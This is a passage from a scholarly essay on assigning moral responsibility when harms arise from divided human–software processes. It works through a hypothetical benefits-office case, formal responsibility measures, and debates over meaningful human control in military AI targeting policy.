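Ignorance excuses people only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. To hold an executive responsible, Thompson doesn't require her to have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. Among 10,000 claimants, some will share a name with somebody else, so an engineer who matched records by name alone should have expected false matches. The caseworker has a stronger excuse if nothing on the screen indicated that the wages belonged to another woman.

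Finally, the supervisor might say, "I had no choice." Thompson compares officials who say this to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain did not choose those alternatives but still chose between them. The supervisor could not have read 340 files in an hour, so it would be unfair to blame the supervisor for failing to. But the supervisor could have told the director that the check had become a formality, and can fairly be held responsible for not doing so.

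It helps to be exact about what someone is responsible for. After an oil spill, it may be impossible to name the person who caused all the environmental damage, but possible to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Likewise, it is harder to say who made this woman homeless than who decided not to compare dates of birth.

Thompson concedes that the faults may still look too small for the harm. A careless matching rule, a phone call nobody made and a routine signature seem minor compared with the loss of a home. But the same mismatch can occur when one person acts alone. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds may kill someone or hit nothing, and the fault is much the same either way.

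### The argument that nobody is responsible

A more radical conclusion is that the claimant's loss falls into a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they helped to cause it, had control over it and knew enough about it.
2. In a divided process, no one person meets all three conditions.
3. So no person is responsible for the harm.

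Most people in the office plainly meet the first condition. The other two are less clear.

| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Over the matching rule, but not over this suspension | Should have expected shared names |
| Caseworker | Could have cleared her | Saw wages that looked genuine |
| Supervisor | Could have held the batch back | Saw a name on a list |
| Director | Over staffing, tools and checks | Depends on what staff and appeals had revealed |

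The second premise is true if "knew enough" means knowing that this woman's wages were wrong, because nobody knew that. But this makes the first premise too strict, since a driver who shuts his eyes doesn't know there is a pedestrian ahead and is still responsible. If the condition requires only what a competent person in that job would have known, the first premise is reasonable, but the second is false of the engineer. The argument looks convincing because readers can easily use the loose meaning in the first premise and the strict meaning in the second.

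Control has the same double meaning. The director could not have stopped this suspension without knowing about it, but could have changed how the office decided on suspensions. Suppose appeals had overturned 20 suspensions the year before because of mixed-up records, and the director read the results and changed nothing. The director then helped cause the later error, could have prevented it and knew it was likely. Tolerating a process can make someone responsible for its results, even if they took no part in the individual decision.

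Responsibility is harder to assign when the caseworkers knew about the mix-ups but couldn't change the rule, while the director could change it but hadn't heard about them. Thompson recognises that, for this reason, looking for whoever designed a bad process can lead back to the problem of many hands. He adds that the people with the power to fix a defect usually should have known about it. A director who runs 10,000 claims a month without giving staff any way to report errors is at fault for that, whether or not the director knew about these mix-ups.

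A real gap in responsibility could remain if, say, a bank changed the meaning of a field in its records without telling anyone and no sensible test would have caught the change. The office would still owe the claimant her money, but her loss might be nobody's fault. Dividing the work makes such accidents harder to tell apart from negligence, but some losses are still caused by negligence.

A group, such as an organisation, might be morally responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the "problem of no hands". *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that such conclusions are drawn too quickly, and makes the same criticism of Thompson's claim that it is difficult in principle to find the responsible individuals.

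### Machines that learn

The phrase "responsibility gap" became common through a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame them for behaviour they could not control, and that the machine cannot take the blame either. This gap can arise with only one maker and one operator, so it differs from the problem of many hands, which depends on the number of people involved and can arise in an office full of clerks with paper files.

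The wrong wages are an example of Thompson's problem, because they came from a fixed rule that anyone could have read. Matthias's problem would arise if the scoring tool retrained itself every month on the office's latest suspensions and began to give high scores to people who had recently moved house, a pattern nobody had intended or noticed.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that this second problem is not really new. It reduces either to many hands or to the older question of whether a collective can be responsible, depending on how one understands the agency of AI. If the retrained tool is only a product of the people who built, supplied and used it, the task is to work out what each of them contributed. If it acts together with them, the question is whether the group they form can answer for its actions.

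The best reply to the reduction is a case in which a programmer writes a learning program alone, trains it on her own data and uses it herself, and it harms a neighbour in a way she could not have foreseen. No one else contributed to the harm, so there is no collective unless the program counts as a member. The reduction therefore doesn't seem to cover every possible case, though it may cover nearly all real ones, since few organisations build their own tools from scratch.

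The programmer may still be to blame, however. She knew the program would keep changing and chose to use it where it could hurt someone. If that was reckless, she is responsible for taking the risk, even though she couldn't predict the result. The same reasoning applies to an office that lets a tool retrain itself and never checks whom it selects.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces "responsibility abundance" and rejects the idea of a responsibility gap altogether. His view fits the case of the wrong wages better than the idea of a gap does. The engineer and the director are both partly responsible, and the supervisor may be too. The difficulty is deciding how much responsibility each of them bears.

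### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Even when many people are responsible for a harm, none of them may come forward. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first was many hands. The second was "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard. The third was blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth was ownership without liability, in which software companies claimed strong property rights over their products but disclaimed responsibility for the damage those products caused.

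Nissenbaum returned to the subject with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which argues that machine learning has made the second and third barriers harder to remove, because some error is unavoidable in a statistical system. If the merging tool is right 99.9% of the time, it will get about 10 of the office's 10,000 records wrong each month. The supplier can call any one of these errors a bug. If the office won't accept that, the supplier can answer that it promised this error rate. Cooper and colleagues object that people chose that rate. The office also chose to stop people's money without a way of finding the ten wrong records.

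These barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists worked on training methods that reduce discrimination by algorithms, rather than dismissing it as unavoidable given the biased data available, and developers now find that excuse harder to use.

Companies can also blame the user. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, co-author of the Sepsis Watch study, calls such a user's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

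One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. Over the Atlantic that night, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. One co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but the crew never showed that they understood it. Then the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the reading and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. The aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

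Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left crews with little practice at flying by hand and then handed control back to them when the situation was already confusing. Air France had also decided to replace probes of that type, but had not yet changed the ones on this aeroplane.

The pilots made grave mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone doesn't clear them. It can even become an excuse, since somebody always has to act last and professionals accept some risk of blame with the job. Thompson's question about realistic alternatives is a useful check. A pilot with a clear display, recent practice and time to think could fairly take most of the blame for pulling the nose up. The supervisor in the benefits office, who has neither the time nor the records, is much closer to a crumple zone.

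### Blame afterwards and duties beforehand

So far, the question has been who is to blame for past harm, which philosophers call backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to do or look after something from now on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* notes that assigning this second kind to a group is less controversial, but one must still explain which norms justify giving a duty to one party over another.

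*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of "responsible": being a cause, having a duty that comes with one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. In the benefits office, each could apply to a different party. The merging tool was a cause. The engineer who wrote the careless rule may deserve the most moral blame, but retired two years ago. The office may be liable for the missing money. The duty to correct the rule now belongs to a data manager who joined last month and has done nothing wrong.

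Blame and duty can fall on different people because blame depends on what someone did and knew at the time, while a duty has to go to someone who can act. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wanted to supplement individual liability with a "social connection model". In Young's view, people whose ordinary actions help sustain an unjust arrangement share responsibility for changing it. A caseworker hired last week could therefore have a duty to report mixed-up records without being to blame for any of them.

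Compensation can be separate as well. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms that many hands produce. Strict liability makes a company or agency pay for certain kinds of harm without proof of fault. The victim then doesn't have to work out who made the mistake, and whoever is best placed to prevent another has a reason to do so.

Porter and colleagues propose that a fair duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. "Check every suspension" is clear enough, but the supervisor cannot achieve it. Buddeberg would require a human reviewer to have time, information, and the ability to weigh the moral and legal considerations. An office that assigns the duty without meeting these conditions has decided in advance to blame the supervisor for mistakes.

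Thompson would have organisations appoint named overseers to monitor how a process works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, it will be clear who is at fault, even when a later failure involves many people. The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but these aims can conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people under scrutiny. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more hands. His solution can work only if the overseers' duties are more exact than those of the people already involved. The EU's AI Act also divides duties among several organisations.

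### Organisations that use language models

Many people have contributed to a general-purpose language model before an office starts using it. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies train such models for many uses, while customers apply them to particular ones, and harm can arise from the mismatch. The developer may share the blame if it was vague about suitable uses. The model may also include components that many people built. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing these contributions as a solvable technical problem.

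Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that tracing is not enough. In Walton's example, a firm trains a system on its old hiring records to predict "high performers", and a recruiter chooses from the ranked list. The recruiter can override the list, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. But she never considered whether the old records contained a good definition of merit. Walton calls this an "answerability gap", in which the person who can be held responsible never judged the standard used to make the decision.

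Walton expects generative AI to widen the gap because its output looks finished. People may also make less effort as the tools improve, as in Athey and colleagues' model. The proposed remedy is for someone to exercise judgement at five points: what the system is for, what standards its output must meet, whether it meets them, whether to act on it, and what final form to vouch for.

Walton, who runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, gives no data for this argument, and it could easily demand too much. A judge who applies a statute also inherits a standard from someone else, yet nobody thinks the verdict lacks an author. The difference is that a legislature debated the statute. Walton allows for this, since the test is which actor set each point and with what authority, and that actor need not be the person at the end. The benefits office's sorting rule would fail the test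 if nobody with the right to set it had considered it.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what autonomous software agents would need to account for their conduct and to demand the same of other agents, including people. They describe three phases of accountability: one party reports what it did, a second party questions it, and the second party reaches a judgement, which may lead to a penalty or a remedy. An agent would have to decide in advance which information to keep in case it was questioned.

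This could make the first two phases much easier in an office where several agents handle one claim. If the agent that merged the records could report that it had matched two women by name alone, the caseworker might find the error in seconds. The third phase is harder to hand over to the agents. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot bear moral or legal duties, so a person or an institution would still have to repay the claimant, and somebody with the power to change the matching rule would have to read the report.

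## Calculating who could have changed the outcome

Blame for an error and the duty to prevent the next one both depend partly on who could have changed the outcome. Computer scientists and engineers have tried to measure this using counterfactual influence, which is how much outcomes would differ if one component of a decision process were removed or changed. The result depends heavily on what replaces the component and what else stays the same.

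### Decisive votes

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any one vote would not change the winner, so a test that changes one vote at a time gives every voter zero influence, even though their votes elected the candidate. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead measure how far each vote was from being decisive. A contribution's "degree of responsibility" is 1/(*k*+1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's switch could change the winner, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1.

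These scores need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the result. The scores of the six winning voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the 11 voters in the other election add up to almost 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the measure, warns that it "does not act like probability at all".

The measure helps little with a chain of decisions like the one at the benefits office. The claimant would have kept her money if the tool had ranked her 401st, if the caseworker had cleared her or if the supervisor had refused to sign. Each contribution was decisive, so each scores 1, and a careful reading of her file scores the same as a ten-second signature. An office could also lower the scores by adding redundant signatures. If ten supervisors signed every batch but one signature was enough, each supervisor's score would fall from 1 to 1/10, even if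 none of them reviewed any more files.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

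The result can depend heavily on how the harm is described. Suppose a competent supervisor would expect one suspension in 50 to be wrong. The supervisor's degree of blame for the same signature is then 2% if the harm is wrongly suspending any particular claimant, but over 99% if it is wrongly suspending at least one of the 340, assuming that the errors are independent.

The scores also depend on which facts the analyst includes. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the analysis includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the children are interchangeable and score 1/2 each. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's score drops to 0. Similarly, an investigator who listed everyone's approvals but left out the merging tool's match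 could calculate the scores correctly and still miss the cause of the claimant's loss.

### Who could surely have prevented the harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) uses a yes-or-no test that follows a process step by step. An agent (a person, company or program) is responsible for a harm if, at some point leading up to it, the agent had a strategy that would certainly have avoided it, whatever everyone else did.

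In their example, three factories stand beside three lakes, and each has one load of waste to dump. Factory 1 can use Lake A or B, Factory 2 can use B or C, and Factory 3 can use A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The factories choose in order, and the harm occurs if the fish in any lake die.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | What Factory 3 can do | Responsible if fish die |
|---|---|---|---|
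| A | B | Save all the fish by choosing C | Factory 3 |
| A | C | Only choose whether fish die in A or C | Nobody |
| B | B | Nothing, because B already has two loads | Nobody |
| B | C | Save all the fish by choosing A | Factory 3 |

Factory 2 is not responsible in the second row because choosing Lake B would not have guaranteed the fish's safety. Factory 3 could still have chosen Lake A. Mohsen and Naumov mention a rival definition, under which the responsible agent is the one that removed the last chance of a harmless outcome. Under that definition, Factory 2 would be responsible in both of the middle rows. Like the commitment point, the definition identifies a single step, so no more than one agent can be responsible.

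Changing who controls the factories can close the gap. If one company owned Factories 2 and 3, it could always make sure the three loads went to three different lakes, so it would be responsible whenever fish died. A company that owned Factories 1 and 2 could not guarantee this, because Factory 3 would still choose last.

Mohsen and Naumov say that a process has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach. With 2-oversight, one faulty agent cannot cause harm unless another agent fails to prevent it. Their main theorem is that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents achieves it. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

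The proof gives each point in the process a number, roughly how many avoidable mistakes it would take from there to make harm certain. A single step can lower the number by at most one, and there is always some step that doesn't lower it. For 2-oversight, one agent controls every point numbered 2 and another controls every point numbered 1. The process cannot get from 2 to 0 unless each agent makes an avoidable mistake.

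By this standard, the benefits office already looks well supervised. It has 2-oversight against wrongful suspension, because the caseworker can prevent it by clearing the claimant and the supervisor can prevent it by refusing to sign. Any process has at least 1-oversight if every harmful result needs the approval of a final reviewer who may refuse. This holds whether the reviewer has an hour or one second for each file, because the definition requires only that a safe move existed, not that the reviewer could have recognised it.

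In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) show how to take knowledge into account. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to pick without knowing which is which. Bob has a winning move, since one of the straws would win, but it would be strange to blame him for missing it. Naumov and Tao count people as responsible only if they had a way to avoid the outcome and knew what it was. Roughly, this means that the same move would have worked in every situation the person could not distinguish from the actual one.

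How this applies to the supervisor depends on what counts as harm. If only wrongful suspensions count, the supervisor knows a strategy that always avoids harm, which is to refuse every suspension. If paying a fraudulent claim also counts, the right decision varies by claim, and a supervisor who sees only names is in Bob's position. If false wage data has also misled the caseworker, neither is responsible and the gap reopens.

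Having several responsible people can also be a drawback. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) worry about a "circle of blame" in which each can point to the others. If a US president vetoes a bill and Congress then fails to override the veto, either of them could have made it law, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao prove that when two agents act in turn, each knowing what the other has done, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is to let one of them decide alone. With more than two agents, the process must eventually reach one agent who can choose any of the outcomes.

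An office therefore cannot have both 2-oversight and a single person to blame. For a payment that covers someone's rent, a second person who can stop a mistake is probably worth having, even if it leads to some argument afterwards about who was at fault.

### Noise that counts as judgement

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* criticises the 1/(*k*+1) score as a guide to design, because it describes one known set of actions after the event. Designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases. The model estimates this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A result that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. The person's share is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the tool's output, divided by the total uncertainty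 about the action:

share = H(action | tool's output) / H(action)

The share is 0 if the tool's output always determines what the person does, and 1 if the person's actions are unrelated to the output.

Suppose a tool flags half of all cases, and a person follows it except for reversing 10% of its outputs at random. Half of the person's actions are still suspensions, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Given the tool's output, one action has a 90% chance and the other has a 10% chance. The remaining entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The person's share is therefore 0.47, nearly half of the result, even though they chose which outputs to reverse at random.

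A person who reversed the same proportion of outputs, but only the wrong ones, would also score 0.47. A person who checked every case carefully and always agreed would score 0. So would someone who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended, because the tool's output would still predict their actions perfectly. The model assumes no random noise inside the process, so all the remaining uncertainty counts as the person's contribution, including any that comes from tiredness or carelessness.

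This can happen with real people. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students acted as factory inspectors and sorted rectangles into a longer and a shorter group. A red or green light showed how an automatic system classified each rectangle. The groups overlapped in length, and for half of the students they were especially hard to tell apart. When these students used an accurate system, their measured share was 46%, but with the best use of the system it would have been only 12%. They scored 2.0 on a measure of ability to distinguish the groups, while the system alone scored 2.3. They would have done better by always following the light, so much of their contribution made the results worse.

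In most of the other combinations of students and systems, the measured share was close to the predicted one. The model is therefore a reasonable warning that when a tool is much better than its user, a sensible user will mostly follow the tool and contribute little, even with the final say. The original model also gives the same share to a person who must approve an action and one who can only veto it, if both use the same information and have time to act.

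The share also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose the only output that matters in the benefits office is whether a claim is in the top 400. Over all 10,000 claims, the caseworkers' share is about 11%, because the list alone predicts nearly every result. Among the 400 files they open, it is 100%, because every file has the same output but only some claimants lose their money. The office could publish either figure without changing how it works.

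### Four audits of the benefits office

A more direct approach is to change one component and see which people's results change. The office could run this test on copies of a month's files, so that nobody's payment depends on it. The results below are hypothetical.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the scores from caseworkers | They suspend 200 of the same 340 people |
| Use a different, equally accurate ranking | About 204 of the suspensions fall on other people |
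| Suspend the top 400 without a caseworker | 60 more people lose their money |
| Sign every batch automatically | No change, judging by the past year |

For the audit with hidden scores, a second group of caseworkers would review the same 400 files in random order. The 140 people the second group didn't suspend are an upper estimate of how many suspensions depended on showing the score, since two groups may disagree even if both see the scores. A third group should repeat the review with the scores visible. If it suspended 310 of the 340 people the first group suspended, ordinary disagreement would explain about 30 of the 140 differences, leaving about 110 for the scores.

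Researchers have run similar tests on real decisions. In the child protection trial in *Better Together*, which covered 4,681 cases, teams could consult the algorithm for a random selection of families. The overall rate of investigation did not change, but teams with access investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. Children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. Comparing only the overall rates of investigation would not have revealed the tool's influence.

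*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a trial that randomly varied whether a judge received recommendations from a tool for assessing defendants before trial. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions to impose cash bail more accurate. This result does not show how much they influenced those decisions, because a tool can correct some errors and cause as many others.

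The audit of the ranking shows how a tool can change who loses their money without changing its accuracy. A different ranking might replace 240 of the 400 files. If caseworkers suspend 85% of the people in the new files, the same rate as before, about 204 suspensions move from one group of claimants to another, and the total stays at 340.

Such a swap would be unusually large. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a hospital choosing which of 1,000 patients to enrol in a care programme. Selections based on similarly accurate models gave the same result for about 95% of patients. If the hospital had 250 places, about 25 would go to different patients under a different model. In the benefits office, the two rankings also agree on about 95% of all claimants, because most are far from the top of either list, but 60% of the files under review are different. An agency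 that reported only the overall agreement would make the ranking seem much less important than it is.

The caseworkers' influence depends on what the office would do without them. If it would suspend all 400 people automatically, removing the caseworkers would add 60 suspensions. If it would suspend nobody without a caseworker's review, removing the caseworkers would prevent all 340 suspensions. The first comparison suits an office considering automating the review, and the second suits one that might abolish it.

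The supervisor approved all 4,080 suspensions in a year, but this is weak evidence that an automatic signature would have had the same effect. The supervisor signed them in 12 monthly batches and so may have made only 12 choices. Someone who refused one batch in ten on average would still have a 28% chance of signing 12 in a row. The possibility of a refusal may also have made the caseworkers more careful. To test this, the office could tell caseworkers in advance that nobody would check certain files, then compare how well they prepared those files and the others.

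### Why the percentages are not shares

One person's suspension can depend on both the score and the ranking. She might have kept her money if the caseworker had not seen her score, and also if another ranking had kept her file out of the pile. The figures for the score (140 out of 340, or 41%) and the ranking (204 out of 340, or 60%) are therefore not shares of the decision. If they were, they would total 101% and leave nothing for the caseworkers, the supervisor or the director.

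Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate what percentage of a disease each risk factor causes. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that these percentages usually total more than 100% when researchers calculate them one factor at a time. Preventing either high blood pressure or high cholesterol might prevent the same heart attack, so that heart attack counts towards both.

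A large percentage can also be uninformative. Levine points out that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being older than 15. In the benefits office, a similar calculation would attribute 100% of the stopped payments to the payment software, because nobody's money would stop without it. Yet the software had no effect on whose money stopped.

*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights that do total exactly 100%, but it gives them to combinations of causes, known as "causal pies", as well as to single ones. The office could similarly sort the 340 people by which changes would have spared them. If hiding the score would have spared the same proportion of people whether or not the new ranking also spared them, the result would be:

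| What would have spared them | People |
|---|---|
| Hiding the score, but not changing the ranking | 56 |
| Changing the ranking, but not hiding the score | 120 |
| Either change alone | 84 |
| Neither change alone | 80 |

These groups add up to 340 only because the table lists the 84 people as a separate group. Splitting those 84 equally between the score and the ranking would be a convention, and no further audit could show it was right.

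### From a difference to a decision

Audits like these can show which people's results depend on a component, and so where a change would have an effect, but not whether the effect would be good. Someone would have to investigate the cases of the 140 people whom caseworkers spared when they couldn't see the scores to find out whether they were mostly honest claimants or mostly frauds. The office would then have to judge how many fraudulent payments it would accept to avoid one wrongful suspension. An audit also can't establish who had the right to choose the ranking, because the choice would affect the same 204 suspensions whether a contractor or a director made it.

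An audit also tests only the changes somebody thinks to try. Hiding the score might not have helped the claimant with another woman's wages on her record, because the caseworker would still have seen the undeclared income. A new ranking might not have helped either, if it used the same merged records. Jain and colleagues found that similarly accurate models can all pass over the same people. Depending on how they generated the models, between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients never got a place under any of them. To find out what would have saved this claimant's payment, somebody would have to suspect the matching rule, and the office would have to rerun her claim with a different one.

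## Who decides on a military target

Armed forces divide the work of choosing a target much as the benefits office divides its work. People gather information, software sorts it and officers approve the result. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of this work a person must control. Nobody can rerun an air strike with one component changed, as the benefits office could with a month's claims to see who would have kept their money. Armed forces also seldom publish enough for outsiders to work out what a different analyst or program would have changed.

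### One attack, four phases

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several armed forces' published doctrine into a four-phase cycle.

| Phase | What people do | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Set the aims of the campaign | No part | Little direct use so far |
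| 2. Target identification | Draw up lists and choose the means of attack | No part | Proposes and ranks targets |
| 3. Mission execution | Find the target and attack it | Selects and attacks | Informs the people who attack |
| 4. Assessment | Judge what the attack achieved | No part | Helps estimate the damage |

Force is used only in the third phase, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. Suppose a command decides to disrupt an enemy's supplies, an analyst later puts one warehouse on a list, and an officer orders the attack a week after that. The officer's order is the commitment point, but the warehouse would not have been attacked if the command had chosen another aim or the analyst another building. The phases also overlap, and what staff learn from one attack can change the next list, so there may be no clear first step.

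Blanchard and Bruun define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Such a weapon comes closer to being an autonomous component than anything in the benefits office, but people still decide in advance what kinds of target it may attack. The weapon applies their general decision to a particular vehicle or person. The commitment point can therefore come at activation, before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit.

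With a decision-support tool, a person makes each decision. If the tool mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the mistake causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake will attack unless something prevents it. The tool is therefore safer when its user is attentive and has other information. But a tool that ranks potential targets also influences which ones its users look at, the same agenda-setting role that the scoring tool has in the benefits office. One faulty ranking can therefore affect many attacks.

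The same equipment can move between the two categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category depends on its settings, rules of engagement and command arrangements. A regulator who classified the Patriot only when the army bought it would miss the most important change in who decides, the switch from manual to auto-fire.

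### Control by an operator or by an organisation

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, put it forward in 2013, and diplomats soon took it up at United Nations talks in Geneva. The phrase was popular partly because it was vague. Nearly everyone could agree that people should keep meaningful control of weapons while disagreeing about what that required.

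In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control precisely by setting two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

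Neither condition requires a person to press a button. A landmine fails the first because it reacts to a child's weight as it does to a soldier's, whatever the person who laid it intended. If an officer approves every proposal from a program that nobody in the chain understands, the process may have a human in the loop and still fail the second. Showing that a system meets the conditions is harder, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to them.

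Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, drew on targeting practice in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) and later work to object that participants in the debate tended to picture one operator with one weapon. In a planned air attack, other people have usually chosen the target, estimated the harm to civilians, taken legal advice and selected the weapon before the pilot takes off. The pilot may never see the target and has to trust most of their work. If control required the pilot to verify those decisions personally, many ordinary air attacks would lack it, even without AI. Ekelhof argued that armed forces exercise control through the whole organisation.

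This is hard to dispute as a description of how large armed forces work, and it resembles what Hutchins found on the bridge of a ship. But it is not enough as a standard for good control, because an organisation can divide control among so many people that each relies on someone else's check, which is the problem of many hands again. The checks also have to be independent. If one program proposes the target, estimates the civilian harm and then assesses the damage, all three results may share the same mistake, as the caseworker's and the supervisor's checks did with the wrong wages.

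Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026) that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who act as a check on one another. An AI tool may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the tool reached its answer.

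### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It is a discrete-system rule because its duties apply to weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the directive's main categories. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A category between these two covers weapons that act alone while an operator supervises and can step in.

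Whatever the category, a weapon's design has to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, both by those who command it and by those who operate it. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

A program that recommends targets from a headquarters fits none of the categories, because it doesn't engage anything. In *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026), a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this omission rests on the mistaken assumption that such tools leave human judgement intact because they only shape the use of force. In their view, the tool narrows the choices before the human sees them.

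The boundary can separate two programs that do the same job. A bill before the Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), uses similar categories. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out potential targets to operators and ranks selected targets by priority. Software that ranks targets is therefore subject to the bill's requirements if it is part of a weapon system, but apparently not if it runs on a planner's computer and a person passes its list to the crew.

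### Attempts to widen the rule

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a further review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the definitions above may have changed. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

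The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system in use but not who has the authority to decide which uses are acceptable.

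The House Armed Services Committee went further on planning tools in its June 2026 version of the annual defence bill, which was still a committee proposal. The bill would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems used for operational planning and target development. Clark called this a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

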